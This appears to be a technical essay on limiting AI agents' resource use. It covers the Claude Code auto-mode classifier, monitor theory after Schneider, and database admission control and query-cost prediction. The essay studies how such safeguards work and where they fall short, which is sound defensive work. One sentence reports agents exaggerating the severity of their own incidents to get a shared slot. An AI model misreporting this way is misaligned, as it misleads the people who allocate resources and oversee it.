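The classifier could get the missing facts, and Claude Code already does something similar for deletions. Before running a command that might discard unsaved changes, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Users can also write a script that attaches notes to a tool call's result for the classifier to read. The same methods could supply a query's estimated cost and the current load on the database. The decision would then depend mostly on those numbers and very little on the label.

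Putting the amount into the label has much the same result. A rule might allow "queries that read fewer than a million rows" or "servers under $5 an hour". Actions with the same label would then vary much less, so the second premise would no longer hold. But such a rule is a resource limit, and software can apply it only by working out the amount before the action runs. A price list gives the hourly rate for a server, but not how many hours the agent will keep it. The database or some other software has to predict how many rows a query will read.

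Some queries do contain a number that looks like a limit. Reschke and colleagues mention SQL's "FETCH FIRST" clause, which caps the number of rows in a result but not necessarily the number the database reads. A query for the ten customers who have spent the most returns ten rows, but the database may have to read all 200 million orders to find them.

The premise about load and accumulated use is hard to dispute, although a company can make load matter less. If the shop gives its agent a separate copy of the database, a heavy query can't delay the checkout. But the copy costs money, and small charges can still add up. The 1,917 requests on dev112's OpenAI key cost an average of about 24 cents each, so a limit of $1 per request might not have stopped any of them. Auto mode makes accumulation more likely because its main benefit is letting agents work longer without interruption.

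### Why a spending limit needs a memory

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before it violates a policy. A permission system that can block an agent's tool calls is this kind of monitor. It has a record of the agent's steps so far, but not of future steps or of what the agent might have done instead.

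These limits restrict the policies a monitor can enforce. A policy has to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs. If a run breaks the policy, it must do so after a finite number of steps. And once it has, nothing that happens later can put it right. In symbols, with P(τ) meaning that the run τ satisfies the policy and τσ meaning τ followed by further steps σ,

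not P(τ) ⇒ not P(τσ) for every σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them.

A spending limit is a safety property. If c₁, c₂, … are the costs of an agent's actions and B is its budget, the policy is that c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B after every action n. Any violation happens at a definite step, and later actions can't undo it because costs are never negative here.

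Schneider describes monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, including at least one starting state, and rules for moving between them. If no rule covers the program's next step, the monitor stops the program. In Schneider's first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, which allows sending. Reading a file moves it to a "file read" state, which has no rule for sending. Sending is the same action in both states, so the monitor allows or blocks it based only on the state, which records whether the program has read a file.

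For a spending limit B, the automaton's state is the total spent so far. An action of cost c moves the automaton from s to s + c if s + c ≤ B. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action. Schneider allows a countable number of states, which is more than enough for a total in whole cents.

A monitor that judges each action alone has only one state, so it always treats the same action the same way. Suppose the budget is $100 and each request costs $1. If the monitor allows the first request, it also allows the 101st, which exceeds the budget. If it blocks the 101st, it also blocks the first, which would have been harmless. It can guarantee the limit only by blocking every action that costs anything. Better cost information would not help, since the monitor in this example already has the exact cost of every request.

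Policies that depend on past actions are common in computer security. Basin et al. (2012), who refine Schneider's theory, give history-based access rules as an example of policies that monitors can enforce. Claude Code has a small policy of this kind, counting blocked actions to decide when to go back to asking the user. Auto mode's published rules include no similar count of rows, seconds or dollars.

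The classifier reads the agent's earlier tool calls along with the new one, but the calls don't show how much each action used. If a user sets a limit in conversation, Claude Code may remove that message when it shortens a long conversation, and the classifier then has no record of the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. A deny rule can block a type of action entirely, but it can't keep a running total of resource use.

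Schneider's theory also covers delay, provided that someone sets a maximum. A promise that no customer will wait more than two seconds is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. A promise only that nobody will be shut out of a resource forever doesn't qualify, because any wait, however long, might end at the next step. To enforce the two-second limit, a monitor needs information about the waiting customers as well as the agent. The database has that information, but a permission system that checks only the agent's tool calls doesn't.

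A company can add a monitor for spending or delay and keep its type-based permissions. Schneider points out that when several monitors run together, the program has to satisfy all of their policies. The shop could keep its rules on deletion and passwords and add a spending limit.

The spending monitor would still need a cost for each action, and it would have to predict that cost to refuse an over-budget action before it starts. Suppose an agent has spent $99 of its $100 budget. A monitor that records costs only after each action will allow one more, and if that action costs $40, the total reaches $139. The monitor could avoid most of the overshoot by checking smaller steps, which in Schneider's theory can be as small as a single memory access, and stopping the action partway through. But whatever the action had used by then would be wasted.

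## How databases decide which queries may run

Database administrators faced overconsumption long before AI agents existed. An analyst who is allowed to read the sales tables can write a query that slows the database for the whole company, often without realising it. KX's *handle long running queries*, a guide for users of its database, warns that one inefficient query can monopolise a shared server and even shut other people out. Databases therefore limit queries' resource use with admission control before a query starts and with timeouts and similar limits while it runs.

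### Why one more query can slow everyone down

Suppose the shop's database can process an average of 10 queries a second, one at a time, and that queries arrive at random. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the mean response time, which includes both waiting and processing:

mean response time = 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

With 8 arrivals a second, the mean response time is 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds. It rises steeply as arrivals approach 10 a second, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit. (The formula assumes that arrivals and processing times follow particular random patterns, so it is only a rough guide to a real database.)

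| Arrivals per second | Mean response time | Total delay that one extra query causes the others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 990 seconds |

The last column follows from the same formula. If λ is the arrival rate and μ the service rate, one extra query adds λ/(μ − λ)² seconds to the other queries' combined waiting time. The average query in every row needs a tenth of a second of processing, but adding one makes other users wait a total of 2 seconds longer when the database is fairly busy, and more than 15 minutes longer when it is almost full.

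Real databases can do worse than the formula predicts, because their capacity falls under heavy load. *Avoiding Bad Query Mixes to Minimize Unsuccessful Client Requests Under Heavy Loads* (Tozer, 2009) measured this on a test version of an online bookshop, where customers gave up after 30 seconds. As requests increased, replies peaked at nearly 14 a second and then dropped to about 11. At the highest load, 30 requests a second, more than half got no reply in time. Much of an overloaded server's work goes to requests from customers who have already left, and real customers add to the load by trying again.

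### Limits on how many queries run at once

The simplest defence is to cap the number of queries. The PostgreSQL database has a setting, max_connections, that limits how many connections can be open at once, usually to 100 by default. PostgreSQL does little more than cap the number of queries and run them in order of arrival, according to *Improving DBMS Scheduling Decisions with Fine-grained Performance Prediction on Concurrent Queries* (Wu, Markakis and colleagues, 2025).

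A good limit on concurrent requests is hard to choose. Tozer found that a limit of 5 turned away many requests that the server could have handled, while a limit of 70 let in so many that they timed out. At some loads, the limit of 70 rejected more requests than a limit of 40, because slow queries took up the available slots. The limit of 40 worked best, but on average 19.6% of requests still failed, compared with 31.9% without a limit. When Tozer increased the share of one heavy query, the best limit fell to 30.

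Even a well-chosen cap does nothing about an agent that runs a single enormous query.

### Refusal by estimated cost

Before a database runs a query, its optimizer compares ways of finding the data and estimates how much work each would take. In Microsoft's SQL Server, a query whose estimate exceeds a set limit returns an error and doesn't run, according to Microsoft's *query governor cost limit Option*. The estimate is nominally in seconds, but Microsoft's *SET QUERY_GOVERNOR_COST_LIMIT (Transact-SQL)* describes the figure as abstract and relative, so a limit of 300 does not mean five minutes. Administrators have to find a sensible value by experience. The default is 0, which turns the check off.

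BigQuery, Google's system for analysing large datasets, can charge by the amount of data a query reads. Users can set a "maximum bytes billed" for each query. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, BigQuery estimates the amount before running the query and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, refuses the query without charge. For clustered tables, which store related rows together, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may refuse a query that would have stayed under the limit. BigQuery also offers a dry run, which returns the estimate without running the query, so a permission system could check this estimate before approving an agent's request.

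Google charges by the amount of data a query reads, so that amount predicts the bill well, but it predicts the computing work less well. Nathan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Scaling in Amazon Redshift*, point out that it doesn't account for the work of joins, the operations that combine tables. A query that pairs every row of one 100,000-row table with every row of another might read only 20 megabytes but produce 10 billion rows, and a one-gigabyte limit on data read would allow it.

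Both systems' limits are also fixed numbers, so they take no account of how busy the database is.

### How Amazon Redshift sorts short queries from long ones

Refusing a heavy query protects other users but leaves the person who sent it without an answer. A gentler method is to run short queries first. Suppose a 60-second query and ten 1-second queries arrive together at a database that runs one at a time. If the long query runs first, the average response time is 65 seconds. If it runs last, the average falls to about 11 seconds, and the long query finishes only 10 seconds later.

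Amazon Redshift, a cloud database for analysing large amounts of data, does this automatically. Saxena, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-WLM*, describe how its workload manager handles each query:

1. A small machine-learning model predicts the query's running time, processor time and memory use. It learns from earlier queries on the same customer's cluster, which is the group of machines that runs the database. For some queries on outside data, Redshift has no useful statistics, so it cautiously assumes a running time longer than 95% of past queries of that kind.
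2. The manager gives the query a priority, with the highest going to short, cheap queries.
3. If the query looks short, it goes to a queue with its own reserved share of the machines. The threshold for "short" is the time within which 70% of the customer's queries finished that week.
4. Otherwise, the query runs on the main cluster if there is enough free memory and processor time and if adding it would not reduce the number of queries finished per minute.
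5. If the main cluster has no room, the query goes to an extra cluster that does, or it waits. Once queries have waited for more than 60 seconds, Redshift can start another cluster, for which the customer pays.

The check in step 4 uses Little's law, which states that the number of queries running equals the number finished per minute multiplied by their average running time in minutes. Suppose four queries are running and take 60 seconds each on average, so four finish every minute. Saxena and colleagues assume that a fifth query lengthens every running time by a quarter. If the new query would take 20 seconds without this slowdown, it takes 25 with it and the others take 75, for an average of 65. The cluster then finishes 4.6 queries a minute, so the manager admits the new one. If the new query would take 120 seconds without the slowdown, the average rises to 90 and the rate drops to 3.3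 a minute, so the query waits. This calculation assumes that processors are the bottleneck, and the slowdown can be worse if memory is short.

Sometimes the model predicts that a long query will be short. If the query runs too long in the short queue, Redshift cancels it and restarts it as a long query. The user notices only a delay, but the work done so far is lost. Letting the query finish in the short queue would be riskier, because each query there gets less memory, and a large one could spill partial results to disk and slow the whole cluster. Redshift also caps the number of queries in the short queue so that a burst of wrong predictions can't overwhelm it.

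In a test with 100 gigabytes of data, 126 queries, or 2% of the total, entered the short queue by mistake. With 3 terabytes, 267 did. That was only 5% of all queries, but 23% of the 1,165 that entered the short queue. The short queue still cut the 40th-percentile response time by more than 90% in the smaller test, although the slowest query took 20% longer.

The extra clusters turn delay into expense. An agent that sends Redshift a flood of heavy queries may not hold up its colleagues at all, but the company pays for the additional machines. Nathan and colleagues describe a later version that can also rent a larger cluster for a single heavy query. The customer chooses one of five positions between "Low Cost" and "High Performance", and the software minimises

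R × C^α,

where R is the average response time, C is the cost and a higher α gives more weight to saving money. Suppose a larger cluster would make the work five times as fast for 1.6 times the cost. At α = 1, the product falls to 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 of its former value, so the software rents the cluster. At α = 4, it rises to 0.2 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 1.3 times its former value, so it does not. How much harm a heavy query does, and whether as delay or as a bill, therefore depends partly on a setting that the agent's user may never have seen.

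A company can also assign each query one of six priorities. If a high-priority query arrives when the cluster is full, Redshift can cancel a low-priority one and run it again later. Giving agents' queries the lowest priority would protect human users even when the predictions of resource use are wrong, although each cancellation wastes some work.

### Limits while a query runs

PostgreSQL's statement_timeout setting, which is off by default, cancels any command that runs longer than a chosen time. The work_mem setting limits how much memory a sort or similar operation can use. An operation that needs more writes to disk, which slows the query down instead of stopping it. Redshift customers can write rules that abort a query once it exceeds a limit on resource use.

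These limits require only a measurement, such as elapsed time or memory used, and a cap on the number of queries requires only a count. Cost limits and short queues rely on a prediction, so they work less well when the prediction is inaccurate.

A database can save a lot of running time by metering queries as they run, without predicting how long they will take. If five of an agent's 1,000 queries would each run for an hour, a 60-second timeout reduces their combined running time from five hours to five minutes. A perfect prediction would save only those remaining five minutes. But the timeout cancels useful long queries along with mistaken ones, whereas a prediction would identify long queries before they started, so the software could move a useful hour-long report to the night.

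The time a query takes also depends on other people's queries. In the queueing example with 9.9 arrivals a second, about 61% of queries take longer than five seconds, although the average query needs a tenth of a second of processing. A five-second timeout would cancel many light queries only because the database was busy.

A timeout does not always end the harm either. In Yugabyte's *How to Handle Runaway Queries in a Distributed SQL Database*, an engineer describes running a read-only query that timed out after 10 seconds, as intended, but the database's throughput then stayed low for about five minutes. On a second try, one machine was busy at first and a different one about five minutes later, which suggests that the database was still working on a query the user thought had stopped.

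### The same query in different company

A prediction made for a query on its own can be badly wrong when other queries are running. *Query Interactions in Database Workloads* (Ahmad, Aboulnaga and Babu, 2009) reports that the same 60 queries took 3.3 hours in one order and 5.4 hours in another. One type of query took 102 seconds alone, an average of 73 seconds in a mix of ten queries, and 1,261 seconds in a mix of five. One query can speed up another by loading data it needs into memory, or slow it down by competing for memory, disks or locks.

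Tozer found the same in the bookshop. The heaviest query, which lists the best-selling books, could finish within six seconds alongside 12, 20 or 27 concurrent queries, depending on the mix. Processor use barely correlated with how long the query took (0.025), so a permission system could have predicted very little in this case by checking how busy the processors were before approving it.

Tozer, Brecht and Aboulnaga (2010), in *Q-Cop*, used the mix to decide which queries to admit. Their system adds up the effect of every query already running. For a new query of type i, the estimated time is

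Est_i = c_i1 n_1 + c_i2 n_2 + … + C_i,

where n_j is the number of queries of type j in the mix, c_ij is the time that each of them adds, and C_i is a fixed amount. In the thesis version, each best-seller query in the mix adds about 0.68 seconds to a new one, while each title search adds 0.03. A new best-seller query should therefore take about 17 seconds alongside 20 others like it, but only about 4 alongside 20 title searches. If the estimate exceeds the time that customers will wait, Q-Cop refuses the query immediately.

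The table shows the average share of requests that failed because the system refused them or they timed out. In the second test, best-seller requests were nearly twice as common, and Q-Cop kept its original model.

| Method | Original requests | More best-seller requests |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Best fixed limit on numbers | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| Query type and number running | 8.6% | 18.8% |
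| Q-Cop | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The third method did well with labels much finer than "read" or "write". Each label stood for one of the bookshop's six main queries, all of which were searches or listings. This supports giving agents a short menu of actions, but it also shows the limits of that approach. Q-Cop required about 42 hours of experiments to model how those six queries affected each other. A new type would require more experiments, and an agent that writes its own SQL may produce a new type every few minutes.

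Wu and colleagues address this problem with a neural network that represents each query by its plan, the tables it uses and its estimated size. Their scheduler sits between the users and the database. It predicts how long a waiting query would take if it started now and how much it would delay the queries already running, including those of other users. In one example, five queries that PostgreSQL ran together took a total of 1,603 seconds, including waiting. The scheduler cut this to 1,224 seconds by holding three of them back.

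Over a day of simulated work based on real customers' usage patterns, the scheduler reduced the average response time on PostgreSQL by 16%, or 28% excluding queries that ran alone. On Redshift, which already has the workload manager, it still reduced the average by 10% to 14%. Wu and colleagues also compared five predictors on concurrent queries. The least accurate was Stage, a Redshift predictor that does not account for other running queries.

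Their tests also show that QShuffler, an older scheduler, can help less when queries are more varied. QShuffler groups queries into types and learns how the types interact. Ahmad and Aboulnaga (2010) reported that it performed up to four times better than the database schedulers of the time. In the newer tests, it improved PostgreSQL's response times by up to 15% when all the queries came from 22 templates, but it barely helped with a pool of 1,000 more varied queries.

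### What agents change

Agents send databases a different mix of queries from the one these methods were built for. An agent often doesn't know which tables exist or what their columns mean, so it tries many small queries before it attempts the real one. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "agentic speculation".

The Berkeley researchers first tested two small models on questions that required a database query. Allowing more attempts raised the success rate by between 14% and 70%, so the agent's user has a reason to allow them. But much of the extra work was repetition, since fewer than 10–20% of the steps in the query plans were distinct when GPT-4o-mini made 50 attempts at each question.

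In a second test, OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two databases. It sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, and only 1.26 of these tried to answer the whole question. The rest explored the tables and columns or tried out parts of the answer. Hints about where to find the data reduced the average to 10.38 queries. The test covered only 22 tasks, and newer models may explore more efficiently. On Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate copies of a database for trying out changes) as humans did, and undid their changes 50 times as often.

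Limits on single queries do little about this pattern, because each query may be small. Suppose the shop's database receives 9.5 queries a second and an agent adds one ordinary query every 2.5 seconds. Arrivals rise to 9.9 a second, and the mean response time goes from 2 seconds to 10. Timeouts and cost limits designed to catch heavy queries would not single out the agent, though a budget for its total use could.

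An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next query slows down when the database does, which limits the damage. This limit doesn't apply when fifty attempts run in parallel.

Liu and colleagues propose redesigning databases around such agents. An agent would attach a note to its queries stating its goal, how accurate the answer must be and whether it is still exploring. The database could then give exploratory queries an approximate answer or a lower priority, and skip those unlikely to add anything. A shared memory would store what earlier agents learned about the tables. The paper presents these ideas as research plans and does not test them. The notes could also be unreliable, because agents write them. Kanchi's agents sometimes exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to get a shared slot, and an agent could likewise exaggerate the urgency of a query.

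Another proposal is to show the agent a cost estimate before a query runs, so that it can narrow the query, for example to California instead of the whole United States. This needs no new kind of permission, and BigQuery's dry run already provides an estimate. However, the estimates must be reliable for unfamiliar queries. Giurgiu and Nidd (2025), in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, doubt that optimizers can provide such estimates, because each exploratory query may touch new tables or columns. They also expect hundreds of simultaneous queries about table names and columns to compete for locks on PostgreSQL's internal catalogue, but they have not measured either problem.

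## How accurately the cost of a query can be estimated in advance

Most estimates of a query's cost are accurate enough to be useful. In a large test on Amazon Redshift, half of the predicted running times were within a factor of 1.6 of the actual time. But a few were off by a factor of more than a thousand, and a query that is predicted to take half a second but runs for ten minutes could easily stall the shop's checkout.

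### From statistics to a price

Before a query runs, the database's optimizer has only statistics that the database collected earlier. In PostgreSQL, these include the number of distinct values in each column, a list of the most common values and a histogram of how the rest are spread. The optimizer uses them to estimate how many rows each step of the query will produce. The technical term for this number is cardinality. Zhang, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *LpBound*, give the textbook formula for the simplest case, a search for one value in a column:

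estimated rows = rows in the table / distinct values in the column.

Suppose the shop has 200 million orders from 4 million customers. For a customer who is not on the list of common values, the estimate is 50 orders.

The optimizer then estimates the cost of the work. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) describes PostgreSQL's cost as a weighted sum of the disk pages it reads and the data it processes in memory. Suppose the cost is 4 units for fetching a page through an index, 1 unit for reading a page in sequence and 0.01 units for processing a row. If the 50 orders are on 50 different pages, finding them through the index has a cost of 50 × 4.01 = 200.5 units. Reading all 2 million pages of the table has a cost of 4 million units, so the optimizer chooses the index.

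But the customer might be a wholesaler with 100,000 orders, just too few to be included in the list of common values. The query then costs 401,000 units, 2,000 times the estimate. The error comes entirely from the estimated number of rows, since the costs per page and per row were correct.

Some newer systems predict time directly. *T3* (Rieger and Neumann, 2025) predicts how long a database will take to process one row in each part of a query plan, then multiplies by the number of rows. At 50 nanoseconds a row, for example, 20 million rows take one second. If the row estimate is ten times too low, the predicted time is too, even if the time per row is accurate. Rieger and Neumann designed their model to work with good row estimates and consider bad ones inevitable for complex queries.

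### How row estimates go wrong

The usual measure of these errors is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate misses the true value in either direction:

q-error = max(estimate / true value, true value / estimate).

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1, and the estimate for the wholesaler has a q-error of 2,000. Q-error doesn't distinguish between overestimates and underestimates, but a permission system has to, because an underestimate lets a damaging query through and an overestimate blocks a harmless one.

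Low estimates often occur because optimizers treat related conditions as independent. Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 2% are Accords. For a query for Honda Accords, the optimizer multiplies the two shares and estimates 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2,000 cars. Every Accord is a Honda, so the true number is 20,000 and the q-error is 10.

Joins pass such an error on and can add their own. Suppose the query also retrieves the cars' service records, and the average car has five. The optimizer estimates 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 records. If Accords are older than average and have ten records each, the true number is 200,000, and the q-error grows to 20. Suppose the query then adds the parts used in each service, which average 4 across all cars but 12 for Accords. The optimizer estimates 40,000 rows, but the true number is 2.4 million, so the q-error is 60. Errors in opposite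 directions can cancel out, but they may not.

The estimates can become meaningless when a query joins dozens of tables. Zhang and colleagues tested 400 queries, each joining at least 33 tables, that searched a network of researchers for particular patterns. PostgreSQL estimated one row for every query, which was too low by a factor of 10 million or more. Another database, DuckDB, gave estimates that were up to a trillion times too high.

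However, the size of the result is easy to predict when an agent makes one of the worst mistakes, leaving out the condition that links two tables. The optimizer only has to multiply the two row counts, with no correlation to estimate. A limit based on its row estimates should catch this query. Subtler mistakes, where the agent links the tables on the wrong columns, are much harder to catch.

### The Join Order Benchmark

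In 2015, database researchers published the Join Order Benchmark, which tests how well query optimizers perform on real data. It consists of 113 handwritten queries on a database of films. Earlier benchmarks made optimizers look better than they were because they mostly used artificial data without the correlations that make optimizers err.

*Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) looks back on a comparison of several databases' row estimates with the true counts at every step of a query. For queries with many joins, the estimates in all the systems were routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more. When the researchers gave PostgreSQL the true counts instead of its own estimates, most queries ran about as fast as before, but a substantial minority ran much faster. With its own estimates, PostgreSQL 9.4 failed to finish about 10% of the queries in a reasonable time.

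A bad estimate can cause a heavy load as well as fail to predict one. If an optimizer estimates 50 rows, it may choose a method that works well for 50 and terribly for 5 million. A query that the permission system approved as light can then put a heavy load on the database, partly because the optimizer chose a method suited to a small query.

The benchmark does not represent any company's actual work. Its queries tend to produce estimates that are too low, whereas on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models, estimates tend to be too high as the number of joins grows. The direction of the error depends on the queries, so a company can't correct for it by multiplying every estimate by ten.

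PostgreSQL has since improved, or at least performs better on this benchmark. In *JOB-Complex*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2025) ran the 113 queries on version 16, which took 312 seconds in total, compared with 157 seconds for the best plans they could find. They then adapted 30 of the queries to include features common in real work, such as linking tables by a text column or by columns that the database's designers never meant to connect. On these, PostgreSQL took 594 seconds, 11 times as long as the best plans, which took 53 seconds. The best of nine machine-learning models chose plans that took about 8 times as long as the best plans.

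An agent exploring tables it has never used may well link them by a name or an email address, so its queries could resemble these 30 more than the original 113.

The two benchmarks point to different causes. Leis and colleagues quote Guy Lohman, a longtime IBM specialist, who estimated in 2014 that the estimated cost per row adds an error of at most 30%, while row estimates can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But PostgreSQL's plans were far worse for the adapted queries than for the originals, even though its row estimates were not much worse. Wehrstein and colleagues conclude that the estimated cost per row is part of the problem. Better row estimates alone may therefore not be enough to predict the cost of difficult queries.

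### Predicting time from past queries

A database that has run a query before has a better guide than statistics. Amazon built its Stage predictor for Redshift around this idea. On average, more than 60% of the queries that Redshift runs are exact repeats of a query from the previous 24 hours, often because a dashboard refreshes itself. Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Stage*, describe three levels:

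1. A cache stores the running times of recent queries. If a query is in the cache, the prediction is 80% of its average time plus 20% of its latest time. For an average of 10 seconds and a latest time of 20, that gives 12 seconds.
2. For a new query, ten small models trained on the same customer's earlier queries predict the running time and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. If that prediction is long and uncertain, a neural network trained on hundreds of other customers' clusters makes a new one. This can take a tenth of a second, longer than many queries, so Stage uses it only about 3% of the time.

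Wu and colleagues tested Stage on 27 million queries from 300 of Redshift's highest-billed clusters.

| Actual running time | Share of queries | Mean error | Median q-error | Mean q-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.2% | 3.7 seconds | 1.92 | 44 |
| 10–60 seconds | 18.5% | 8.5 seconds | 1.18 | 72 |
| 1–2 minutes | 0.6% | 50 seconds | 1.38 | 252 |
| 2–5 minutes | 0.3% | 126 seconds | 1.59 | 307 |
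| Over 5 minutes | 0.3% | 744 seconds | 1.48 | 1,084 |

Half of the queries that ran for more than five minutes had a predicted time within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, which would be accurate enough for most permission systems. But a tenth of the predictions for these queries were off by a factor of more than six, and a few were so far off that the mean q-error exceeded 1,000. Those few were presumably underestimates, because a q-error of 10,000 for a five-minute query means a prediction of either 0.03 seconds or, less plausibly, 35 days.

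The queries that run over five minutes also account for about a third of the total error in seconds, although they are only 0.3% of the queries. Wu and colleagues say long queries are hard to predict because they are rare, which gives the models few examples to learn from, and because their running times vary more. The same query can take tens of seconds one time and several hundred the next, depending on what else the cluster is doing.

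In a simulated replay of the customers' work, Stage reduced the average response time, including waiting, by 20% compared with Redshift's previous predictor. Perfect predictions would have reduced it by 44%. Stage did worse than the previous predictor on just under 10% of the clusters. One possible reason is that a more accurate prediction can still lead to a worse decision. If a 30-second query is predicted to take 5 seconds, it goes into the queue for short queries and delays them. A prediction of 900 seconds is much less accurate, but it puts the query in the right queue.

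Agents' queries are hard for Stage to predict because so many of them are new. In the Berkeley tests, most of the repetition in agents' work was in individual steps, but Stage's cache works only when the whole query matches. The mean error was 4.8 seconds for queries in the cache. For other queries, the ten small models had a mean error of 21.5 seconds, slightly more than the previous predictor's 19.1.

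Training on more customers' data does not solve this. The neural network did better than the small models on the queries for which their predictions were least certain, with a mean error of 135 seconds instead of 165, but it did worse on new queries as a whole. Wu and colleagues found that nearly identical plans with nearly identical cost estimates could take very different times to run for different customers. As of 2024, Amazon had deployed the first two levels but not the third.

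### The 22 longest queries

Pathak (2026), in *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses*, tested a prediction method on unfamiliar databases, which is closer to an agent's situation. The method predicts how much computing work a query will do in BigQuery, which Google measures in slot-time. A slot is a fixed share of processor, memory and network capacity, and a slot-minute is the use of one slot for a minute.

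Pathak trained a model on 749 queries from seven installations of a cloud analytics system and tested it on 746 queries from two others. The inputs included the amount of data to be read, the text of the query and a complexity score. For example, each ordinary join adds 3 points to the score and each JavaScript function adds 6. Queries that score 26 or more go to a separate model for complex queries.

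The model explained 74% of the variance in slot-time. The next table compares its mean error, in slot-minutes, with that of a baseline that predicts the same average for every query.

| Queries | Number | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 746 | 1.17 | 5.96 |
| At least 0.01 slot-minutes | 282 | 3.10 | 4.95 |
| At least 20 slot-minutes | 22 | 19.45 | 16.48 |

The overall figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because 464 of the queries used almost no computing time and the model correctly predicted close to zero for them. For queries that used a noticeable amount of computing time, it still reduced the error by 37%. But for the 22 longest, it did worse than the baseline, and its predictions were generally too low. These queries are 3% of all queries but account for about half of the model's total error.

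The baseline for the long queries was probably the average of those 22 queries, though, which gave it an unfair advantage because nobody could use that average without already knowing that a query would be long. Pathak describes the baseline as the average of the whole test set, 4.5 slot-minutes, but that can't produce an error of 16.48. Each of the 22 queries used at least 20 slot-minutes and the longest used about 125, so predicting 4.5 for all of them would miss by more than 20 on average. The model did slightly better than that.

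Twenty-two queries are also too few to settle which method is better. The gap between 19.45 and 16.48 totals about 65 slot-minutes over all 22, and a better prediction for the longest query alone could have closed it. Pathak does not give the individual errors or a margin of error. The queries all come from one company's kind of work, so the result might be quite different elsewhere.

The cause of the low predictions is uncertain too. Pathak attributes them to conditions that the model had no data on, such as competition for slots, but did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained too few long queries, only about 22 if they were as rare there as in the test data.

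Pathak excluded every query that reached the time limit, so the longest-running queries may be missing from the data. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, since the records include only when such a query stopped, not how long it would have taken. But it removes some of the most important cases for predicting damage. A model trained only on queries that finished has no examples of runaway queries, and a test without them can't show whether the model would recognise one. Pathak suggests training a second model to predict which queries will time out.

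Mean error is also an imperfect measure for a permission system, which depends on whether each prediction falls on the correct side of a limit. Suppose the shop refuses any query predicted to need more than 15 slot-minutes. If a query needs 100 slot-minutes and the model predicts 30, the error is 70, but the shop still refuses it. If a query needs 22 slot-minutes and the model predicts 12, the error is only 10, but the shop allows it. Pathak doesn't report how many of the 22 long queries, or how many of the short ones, had predictions above a given limit, which one would need to know to judge the model as a safeguard.

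### Accurate models that choose worse plans

Researchers have tried for years to replace optimizers' fixed formulas with machine learning. In 2025, Leis and colleagues reported that industry had not widely adopted these methods for estimating rows or choosing plans, partly because they take a lot of resources to train and their mistakes are hard to predict. (Redshift's learned predictors supplement its optimizer.) Database companies are also cautious because users rarely notice faster queries but quickly complain about slower ones.

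Heinrich and colleagues tested seven learned cost models against PostgreSQL's formulas. On a film database that some of the models had never seen, all seven predicted running times with a smaller median q-error than PostgreSQL's cost converted to seconds. The researchers then used each model for three decisions an optimizer has to make.

The first was the order in which to join tables. Over 70 queries, the plans chosen using PostgreSQL 10's cost model took 518 seconds in total. The best learned model's plans took 530 seconds, the worst learned model's took 830, and the best possible plans took 446. PostgreSQL 16's cost model did somewhat worse than the best learned model.

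The second decision was whether to use an index or read a whole table. Random choice would score 0.5 on the researchers' accuracy measure. PostgreSQL and DACE, a learned model that uses PostgreSQL's cost as an input, both scored 0.64. Several of the other models did no better than chance.

The third was which algorithm to use for a join. On the film database, DACE picked the fastest algorithm for 82% of the queries, while PostgreSQL 10 did so for only 60%. PostgreSQL's choices still took less time in total, because DACE's mistakes added more time.

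Much of the trouble came from the training data. The models had learned from queries that PostgreSQL had already optimized, run under a 30-second time limit. As a result, the data included few index scans, and only ones where the index helped, so many of the models learned that an index is always fast. As in Pathak's study, the training data lacked the most resource-intensive cases. Most of the models improved when the researchers added 500 simple queries, each run with and without an index and without a time limit. One of them then beat PostgreSQL 10, with 95 seconds against 116.

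An optimizer only has to rank plans correctly to choose one, but a permission system that refuses queries depends on the size of the estimate. A model that predicts ten times too much for every plan still ranks them perfectly, but it would make the permission system refuse many harmless queries. These results therefore don't show that PostgreSQL's cost is the better number for refusing queries. The learned models' estimates were usually closer, though they made a small number of very large errors, which a median doesn't show.

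### Ranges instead of a single number

A permission system could treat doubtful predictions differently if it had a measure of how doubtful they are. Stage provides one for new queries by comparing its ten small models. If they all predict between 4 and 6 seconds, the query probably resembles earlier ones. If they range from 2 seconds to 10 minutes, it probably doesn't. Stage adds this disagreement to each model's own estimate of the noise in the data:

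uncertainty = variance between the models' predictions + average variance that the models themselves predict.

On a typical cluster, this figure ranked queries by their actual error fairly well, scoring 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random order. The shop could let an agent run queries that are confidently predicted to be short and refer uncertain ones to a human. But the scores were very low on some clusters, generally those with few queries to learn from. An agent that has just started work on a new database would face the same problem.

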